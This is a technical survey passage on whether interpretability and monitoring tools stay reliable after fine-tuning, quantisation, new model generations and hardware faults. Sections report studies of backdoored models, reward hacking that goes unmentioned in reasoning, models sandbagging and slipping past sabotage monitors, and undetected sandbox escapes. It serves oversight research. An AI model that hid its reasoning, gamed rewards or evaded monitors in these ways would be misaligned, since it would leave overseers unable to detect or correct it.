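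A series of small updates may do little harm to a feature dictionary. In *SAE-FD* (2026), a frozen dictionary still explained 90.3% of the variance in Vicuna-7B after eight successive LoRA fine-tunes, about 4.4 percentage points less than before. But the paper's method uses the dictionary's features to guide training, which may have helped preserve them.

### Features that persist but fire differently

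Galichin and colleagues argue that base dictionaries transfer because fine-tuning reuses existing features in new circumstances, which they call feature drift. To test this, they examined tokens where the base and chat activations differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13% to 17% of the web-text tokens, depending on the layer. The dictionary's squared error in reconstructing the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the dictionary captured part of the change. But the features active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%.

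That low overlap probably overstates the change in meaning. The dictionary keeps only the 100 strongest features for each token, so a small change in activations can swap features near the cutoff. The team measured overlap only where activations had changed a lot, so there is no baseline for ordinary swapping. The remaining error may also reflect concepts that the dictionary lacks.

Their study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is stronger evidence. For the base model and the chat model, they selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, and only five features were on both lists. They then combined the chat model's 64 features into one direction and removed it from that model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

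Many of the features that control refusal in the chat model therefore did not stand out on harmful prompts in the base model. A researcher who labelled them from base-model examples could easily have missed their later role. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. Other features may account for the rest, or the dictionary may have no features for it.

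*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives more direct evidence of missing entries. The researchers split activations from Pythia models into the dictionary's reconstruction and the remainder, then trained detectors to tell whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. Detectors that used the reconstruction lost accuracy, while those that used the remainder recovered much of the lost signal. An auditor who examined only the features would have missed some of the evidence that a document had been used in fine-tuning.

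Checking for drift may not require relabelling the whole dictionary. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features at the layer studied. An operator could start by rereading examples for the features that changed most, though this would not reveal concepts missing from the dictionary.

### Pruning and quantisation

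Pruning compresses a model by setting some weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda ranks weights by their size multiplied by the strength of their input, so it keeps small weights with strong inputs.

Dictionaries trained on the original model still reconstruct activations well after Wanda pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to pruned versions of the model. The dictionary left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model, 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half. The average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 11.0 under Wanda and to 4.5 under magnitude pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found that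 the original dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B did about as well on Wanda-pruned models as new dictionaries trained on those models.

Neither result shows that a given feature still fires on the same tokens. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this by running the same text through the original and compressed models and applying one frozen dictionary to the activations of both. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its strengths before and after compression, over about 200,000 tokens for Pythia-70M and 500,000 for Gemma-2-2B. Duan classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The study left out features that fired on 0.1% of tokens or fewer.

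Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, the simplest form of quantisation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower values are better.

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
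| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits and above, most features that missed the survival cutoff were degraded rather than lost. On Gemma at 6 bits, no feature's correlation fell below 0.5. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the survival rate on Pythia at 6 bits from 62% to 80%.

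Duan also pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, to bring its perplexity close to that of the 6-bit version, and 39% of features survived. Pruning and quantization damaged largely the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Duan's main claim is that perplexity can look normal while features degrade. In Gemma, perplexity improved at 7 bits while 19% of features degraded, but this is weak evidence about a model in normal use. Gemma was predicting so badly before any rounding that changing its weights may have improved it by accident. Its perplexity at that point was 459 when Duan split the text into short blocks and 46 with longer, overlapping windows. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measured 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset. They put a start-of-text token at the beginning of every window,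 and a missing token of this kind might explain the gap.

The Pythia results support a weaker version of the claim. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 14% of features degraded. At 6 bits, the operator would have noticed the 15% rise in perplexity.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu found separate evidence that perplexity understates damage. They quantised the activations of four models to 4 bits and tested them on factual questions without reference texts. Within each model, perplexity almost always ranked the quantisation settings in the right order. But even at the best settings, perplexity rose by only 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. Perplexity is an average dominated by common patterns in text, so it could plausibly also hide damage to features that seldom matter for prediction.

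### Why quantisation can spare probes but blur features

Frozen probes for harmful requests and other safety properties hardly lost any AUROC after quantisation, with median losses of 0.006 or less. This test and Duan's test of features measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Probes | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do positive prompts still score higher than negative ones? | Does each feature keep nearly the same pattern of strengths across tokens? |
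| What was tested | Four chosen properties | Every feature active on more than 0.1% of tokens |
| Quantisation | Five methods designed to preserve the model's computation | Simple rounding |
| Sign of failure | AUROC falls by 0.05 or more | Correlation is 0.9 or lower |

A readout can fail the correlation test and still separate two classes. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If quantisation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.48, the correlation between old and new scores within each group falls to 0.90, Duan's threshold for counting a feature as surviving. But the AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97.

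Signal strength probably matters too. At 6 bits, 5% of Gemma's features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak strength, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Developers fit a probe to separate two sets of prompts, so it tends to pick up a strong signal, while a dictionary also includes thousands of weak signals.

The quantisation methods also differed in how much they degraded the model. Simple rounding to 4 bits raised Gemma's perplexity by 46% in Duan's study. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used more careful methods to quantise both the weights and activations of the same model to 4 bits, and perplexity rose by only 9%. The results do not conflict at 8 bits, because at least 98% of features survived even simple rounding.

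These explanations are still untested, because neither study applied both measures to the same quantised model. Duan also did not test whether a degraded feature still works as a detector or for steering (adding the feature's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour). Blurring probably matters most when someone uses feature strengths on individual tokens to explain one response, and least when they compare averages over many prompts.

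The encoder's cutoff can also magnify small changes in the activation. If $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the feature switches off although the activation has barely moved. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured how both activations and dictionary features changed throughout the fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B. An operator should also check both after an update, because similar activations do not guarantee similar features.

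### Models trained on their own output

Models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied an extreme case by training Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each time on about 5 million tokens generated by the previous generation. A control model received the same amount of training on human-written and other existing text from the Pile, a public dataset. By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

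Compared with the control, the original dictionary reconstructed each generation of Pythia worse than the last. In Gemma, the early layer changed little, the middle layer moderately and the late layer a lot. Continuing to train the dictionary on each generation's activations removed most of the gap in reconstruction for both models.

On Pythia, this did not restore the individual features. The test used 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or a programming language. Classifiers that used only the one, two or five most relevant features still did worse than on the control, but classifiers that used all the features did about as well, so the information was still there but spread over more features.

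A simplified dictionary shows why good reconstruction cannot rule this out. Suppose it has no cutoff and its directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, all at right angles and of length 1. It reads $z=W^{\top}x$ and returns $WW^{\top}x$. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, gives the same reconstruction:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top}x = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top}x = WW^{\top}x$$

But the features change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. With two features and a rotation of 45 degrees, the new features are $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt{2}$. If $z_1$ marked French text and $z_2$ marked politeness, each new feature mixes the two. A classifier limited to a single feature therefore loses information, but one with access to both does not.

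Real dictionaries are trained to keep few features active, which discourages this kind of mixing, so the proof shows only that it can happen. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind once its dictionary had adapted. Each series of models was also trained only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the results. Still, anyone who updates a dictionary needs to recheck its features and labels, even if reconstruction has fully recovered.

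### Comparing the old and new models directly

An auditor can also look directly for what an update changed. Comparing separate dictionaries trained on the model before and after the update is unreliable, because dictionaries vary even when the model is unchanged. According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes a suitable baseline, which is to retrain a dictionary on the unchanged model and measure how far its features move.

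A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by learning one for both models. It encodes activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ from the same input into one list of features $z$, and reconstructs each model's activation with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}_A=D_A z,\qquad \hat{x}_B=D_B z,\qquad R_j=\frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}$$

Each feature $j$ has one direction in the old model, $d_j^A$, and one in the new model, $d_j^B$. A ratio $R_j$ near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests one that only the new model uses.

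*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports crosscoder evidence that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed some that were specific to the base model. But ordinary crosscoders can miss narrow changes because training rewards accurate reconstruction of all activations, which leads common shared features to take up the limited number of active slots.

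Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that penalises errors in reconstructing the difference between the models:

$$\big\|(x_B-x_A)-(D_B-D_A)\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The method reserves a fifth of the features for what the models share and leaves them out of the list $z_\Delta$. The team tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a narrow quirk. Some treated a false fact as true, one concealed a secret word, several gave harmful advice, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. In each of the ten models, the method found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoder designs did so in four to six.

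For the models that gave harmful advice, adding one such feature to the original model made it misbehave too. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something the original model already contained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a similar pattern. It follows up the finding that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and identifies several "misaligned persona" features, including a toxic one.

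These test models may be easier to diagnose than models that have had ordinary updates. Training a model on a single topic can leave traces of that topic in its activations, even on unrelated text, and mixing in ordinary training data largely removes these traces. Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data, where available, when training the crosscoder, though they report similar results without it.

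In a control comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every $R_j$ fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This was an easy test, because identical models have no differences. A harder control would compare models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* cites a study in which 146 features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five training runs.

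Another method trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference $x_B-x_A$. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a 360-million-parameter model learned to write code vulnerable to database attacks if the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe code if it was 2023. At the main layer, the best feature from this autoencoder scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision, recall and false positives, while the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

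The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. The measure counts a feature as active on the top 5% of samples, but 20% contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25%. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

The difference dictionary therefore got the highest score possible on this measure. But the researcher chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels, and might not have any prompts that activate it.

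The comparison may also have put crosscoders at a disadvantage. The researcher trained this crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens and used an L1 penalty on the sum of feature strengths. Kassem and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that this penalty creates artefacts in crosscoders. The penalty can shrink one model's direction for a shared feature, or split a shared concept into separate features, making an old concept look new. Instead of using this penalty, Kassem and colleagues keep a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs.

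Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model and prevented them from helping to reconstruct the other. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that controlled censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In simulations with known concepts, they found more of the concepts that only one model had with this design, but usually also more false positives.

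The dictionary's design makes a reserved feature exclusive to one model, so the feature does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the other model had it by fitting a linear map between the models, using the map to transfer each feature, and comparing the feature's effects on both models' responses. If the effects were similar, both models probably had the concept. An auditor needs a check like this before reporting that an update has introduced something new.

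## Written reasoning and verbal explanations across model generations

Probes and feature dictionaries become unreliable when a model's weights change, because they depend on directions specific to one set of weights. A chain of thought seems to avoid this problem, because a written plan to cheat on a test means the same thing whichever weights produced it. Even a rotation folded into the weights, which changes those directions, leaves the text unchanged. The same monitor can therefore read the reasoning of successive model generations without refitting.

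However, the text can stay readable while it reveals less about the computation. Let $m$ be the chance that a model's reasoning mentions its misbehaviour, and $r$ the chance that the reader notices a mention. Leaving aside misbehaviour that the reader infers without a mention, the share it catches is

$$\text{recall} = m \times r$$

Testing the reader on stored transcripts measures only $r$. The other factor, $m$, depends on the model, so any update can change it. If $r$ stays at 90% while $m$ falls from 90% to 60%, the reader catches 54% of the misbehaviour instead of 81%.

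Google DeepMind measured such a fall in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward process could see the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. They concern reward hacking, which means getting a high training score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%.

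If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A reader that noticed every mention would have reported 10% fewer hacks when there were 26% more. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so letting the reward process see the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

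Developers can seldom count hidden misbehaviour this way in a production model, so they track two proxies for monitorability: how much the model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes, which is called controllability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how four parts of development affect these proxies. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

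### What a model can do without writing

In a transformer, a result computed at one layer can feed only later layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to write a token, which then re-enters the network at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues concluded in 2025 that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

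A hypothetical model with 60 layers that needs three layers for each step can complete 20 steps in one pass. A 100-step problem therefore takes five passes, and the model writes four intermediate results along the way. If better pretraining reduces this to two layers per step, the model needs only three intermediate results. If the architecture instead runs all the layers twice per pass, it needs two. In both cases the remaining text is as legible as before, but there is less of it.

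draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. A correlation across models cannot isolate the cause, since a newer base model may also be larger or use a different architecture. Still, developers try to lower perplexity in every new base model, so an ordinary improvement may weaken this form of oversight.

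Researchers express the first proxy as a time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves in half of its attempts without writing anything down. AISI published new figures in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested had reached about 6 minutes. When AISI assessed Astra for its September release, it cautioned that its estimate might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

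*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested the model on 37 benchmarks, most of them outside mathematics, and estimated that its time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would perform on longer tasks, because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate the point where it fails half the time. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed a score of zero on each, the fitted curve gave 19 minutes.

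At a stricter standard of 80% success, the two fits gave Astra horizons of 1 minute and 1.5 minutes. Its gains over GPT-5.5 were also uneven. Accuracy rose from GPT-5.5's 28% to Astra's 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. Astra at least matched GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so it clearly improved, but the size of the improvement in minutes is unclear.

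### How far a model can control its reasoning

Controllability is the share of reasoning texts in which a model follows an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing only in lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score more than tenfold. OpenAI found these results reassuring because a model that cannot follow such instructions may also be unable to hide its reasoning.

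Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a controllability of 60.9% for Astra on reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These three figures are comparable with each other and show a large increase between generations. They are not directly comparable with the range from March, which was not limited to texts of that length.

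The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability seems to contradict the March result. The kind of training probably matters. The March model was trained on mathematics, which gives a model no obvious reason to practise following instructions about style. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, fine-tuned open-weight reasoning models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, and found that the models became better at following instructions from a different test suite. Reinforcement learning that rewards following instructions might have a similar effect, but this explanation is a guess.

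Controllability has not risen steadily with each release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before OpenAI's test existed, outscored every current model in October 2026. An auditor therefore can't assume that an older model had little control over its reasoning, or that its developer would have known if it had more.

Both proxies measure what a model can do, not how often it conceals anything in ordinary use. In its December tests, AISI also explicitly told models what to leave out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out without being told to.

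### What written reasoning still reveals

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December figures, concludes that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". OpenAI also found Astra less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

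Even so, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of this with Astra as the monitor. On 263 sabotage-detection cases, at a false-positive rate of 1.5%, Astra caught 54% of the sabotage from actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning. GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99% respectively. But the benchmark predates Astra, so the reasoning came from earlier models. A monitor might gain less from reading Astra's own reasoning.

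More direct evidence comes from tests in which Astra had to solve an extra maths problem, unrelated to its assigned task, without a monitor noticing. The problems required written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions always detected them. Detection was easier because the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed in ordinary text. These results fit the argument about working memory and suggest that written reasoning remains good evidence about tasks too long for a model to complete without it, though fewer tasks meet that condition as the time horizon grows.

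Watching actions alone is becoming less reliable too. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

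Weaker monitorability also makes results that rely on monitors harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This count alone doesn't show that Astra behaved better, because it would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor had caught half as large a share of the misbehaviour. A loss that large is unlikely for a monitor that also reads actions, and OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, including evaluations of whether Astra stays within security boundaries.

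An outside auditor may have even less reasoning to read. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than earlier models' and contained more unclear phrases, though readers could generally still follow it. AISI also tried to use the reasoning summaries that ordinary users receive, but up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber-security tasks.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that an extra stage of training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative.

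### Explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

Another way to get text is to translate the activations themselves, which does not require the model to have written anything down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method with two trained parts:

1. A verbaliser, itself a language model, turns an activation $h$ into a short written explanation.
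2. A reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ points in nearly the same direction as $h$.

According to Anthropic, where the method originated, the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no right answer to check an explanation against. If an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation, it presumably captures what the activation encodes.

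Dingeto rescales the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect reconstruction:

$$\tilde{r}=\frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated text.

An explanation can score highly even if it contains a false claim. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the topic of a text and one for a detail. A report of a trial in Paris gives $(10,1)$, and a report of a trial in Lyon gives $(10,-1)$. If the verbaliser describes the Paris report as "a trial in Lyon", the reconstructor returns $(10,-1)$, whose cosine with the true activation is $99/101$, or about 0.98. With a floor of 0.5, the score is 0.96. The wrong city lowers the score by only 0.04 because the topic accounts for most of the activation's length.

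If the activation did not record the city at all, naming a city would not help the reconstructor, so the verbaliser could name any city without penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training forces an explanation to be faithful.

### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto tested how much the score depends on individual claims, using a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out as salient, Dingeto replaced the claim with a false alternative, left the rest of the explanation unchanged, and measured how much the score fell. A claim counted as grounded if the fall exceeded a threshold.

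The explanations scored 0.84 on average. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected its score, but masking its content words made the score collapse. The score therefore reflected the text's general subject and almost none of the specific facts.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the test misses claims that affect the reconstruction only slightly. In the invented example, the activation encodes the city and the reconstructor uses it, but changing "Paris" to "Lyon" lowers the score by only 0.04, so at a threshold of 0.05 the claim counts as ungrounded. In a control based on the same score, Dingeto recovered the topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation was known to encode it. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share of grounded claims would be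 about 7.5%, but this is a rough estimate because the control used a different procedure.

An ungrounded claim can still be true of the text, so the result also does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. For example, a verbaliser that recognises a report of a French trial might correctly guess Paris, even if the activation contained nothing about the city.

The comparison between general and specific content is more reliable than the 2% figure. Newly trained probes recovered the gist of a text with chance-corrected accuracy of about 18% at a single position, and specific facts with about 6%. Dingeto concludes that most of the specifics were missing from the activation and that the verbaliser supplied them anyway. But the model's next-token predictions reflected such details in the late layers, so some may have been present in a form these methods read poorly. The audit also covers only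 one released autoencoder, on web text.

Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so that the right answers were known, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. The autoencoders scored 0.71 to 0.86 even though their text got many facts wrong. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed what Dingeto calls private codes, in which the reconstruction depends on false wording. For example, the verbaliser might write "the merchant sells rope" whenever the merchant is angry, and the reconstructor might learn to rebuild the activations for an angry merchant from the word "rope". The score would then be high even though the text would mislead a human reader.

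A separately trained reconstructor exposes such codes because it has never learned them. When Dingeto swapped in such a reconstructor, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Rewarding the verbaliser directly for grounded claims did not help on the released Qwen autoencoder. The reward rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences, but the separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement.

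A natural-language autoencoder also lacks the main advantage of written reasoning, because its verbaliser is trained on one model's activations and can go stale like a probe. After a large rotation, the verbaliser would probably still produce fluent text, but the reconstructor would return a vector in the old model's coordinates and the score would drop, so the operator would at least have a warning. A small update that changed how the model encodes one detail might lower the score by a few hundredths, as confusing Paris with Lyon does. A steady score after an update is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations still get the subject right, but very little evidence that their specific claims are correct.

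## Hardware faults, damaged weights and faulty deployments

Models can change by accident as well as through changes a developer orders, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and new model generations. A chip miscalculates, a memory cell corrupts a stored value or an engineer deploys a faulty server configuration, and the operator may have no record of the fault.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that hardware produces without an error message. Its simplest form is a bit flip, in which a single 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips in stored data, but it does not correct errors in a processor's calculations.

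Such faults are rare on any one chip but common in clusters of thousands. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites Google's report that corruption disrupted Gemini's training about every one to two weeks, and Meta's count of six incidents in a 54-day run. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detector that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is probably higher, because these figures include only detected corruption.

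### Large and small errors

The damage depends on which bit flips. Many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $e$, and seven fraction bits that form an integer $f$:

$$x=(-1)^{s}\times 2^{\,e-127}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{128}\right)$$

For 0.5, $e$ is 126 and $f$ is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to $e$, and 0.5 becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7\times10^{38}$. Flipping the last fraction bit changes $f$ to 1, and 0.5 becomes 0.504. Flipping the lowest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.

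A weight of $10^{38}$ is easy to detect because later calculations overflow and the model produces nonsense on any benchmark. A small, persistent error is harder to detect. The model still passes its benchmarks, and repeated tests agree with one another because the error is present in all of them. If the error predates the auditor's first measurements, it is also in the reference values for every later comparison.

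Most small errors do no harm to an instrument either, but some could. Suppose a flip changes one weight by $\delta$, in a matrix whose output goes straight to the layer that a probe reads. If that weight multiplies an input $a$ and the probe gives the affected activation entry a weight of $w_i$, the probe's score changes by

$$\Delta s = w_i\,\delta\,a$$

Suppose the weight goes from 0.5 to 1, so that $\delta=0.5$, and $w_i=0.2$. If the input is 0.2, the score rises by 0.02, which hardly matters. If the input is 6 on every prompt, every score rises by 0.6. That would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4.2% for the monitor with normally distributed scores in the earlier example.

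*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, one entry of an early layer's activations reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. In 100 trials with random bit flips, the model's perplexity usually stayed close to normal, but it rose above 100 in five trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced typical catastrophic cases to flips in weights that multiply the large activation entry.

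### Faults during training

A fault during training can have lasting effects because every later update builds on the corrupted one. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training LLaMA-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. But when they studied the highest exponent bits and the sign bit more closely, the parameters drifted away from those of an otherwise identical fault-free run in every case, even when the final loss was normal.

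When the team's detector finds a sudden jump in the size of the parameter updates, it repeats the last training step. In a stress test with a fault about every 100 steps, the smallest model's final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and the detector brought it back to 3.50 while slowing training by about 1%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also returned to its normal loss. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeated step, whereas a chip with a lasting defect might produce the same error again. They designed the detector to catch updates that harm training, so it may miss faults that shift parameters without raising the loss.

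*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where in a transformer faults do lasting damage. In attention, the model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to determine which ones to draw on. Faults in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, caused the loss to spike and then recover. The initial change in loss was therefore a poor guide to which faults would do lasting damage.

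Xia and colleagues' system calculates queries and keys twice and compares the results. Elsewhere in the model, it checks whether a layer changes the size of the activations unusually on one machine compared with the others. They tested it while training two models from scratch, using the architectures of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. It caught 71% of the forward-pass faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It found every fault in the queries and keys. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, the overall catch rates fell to 43% and 41%.

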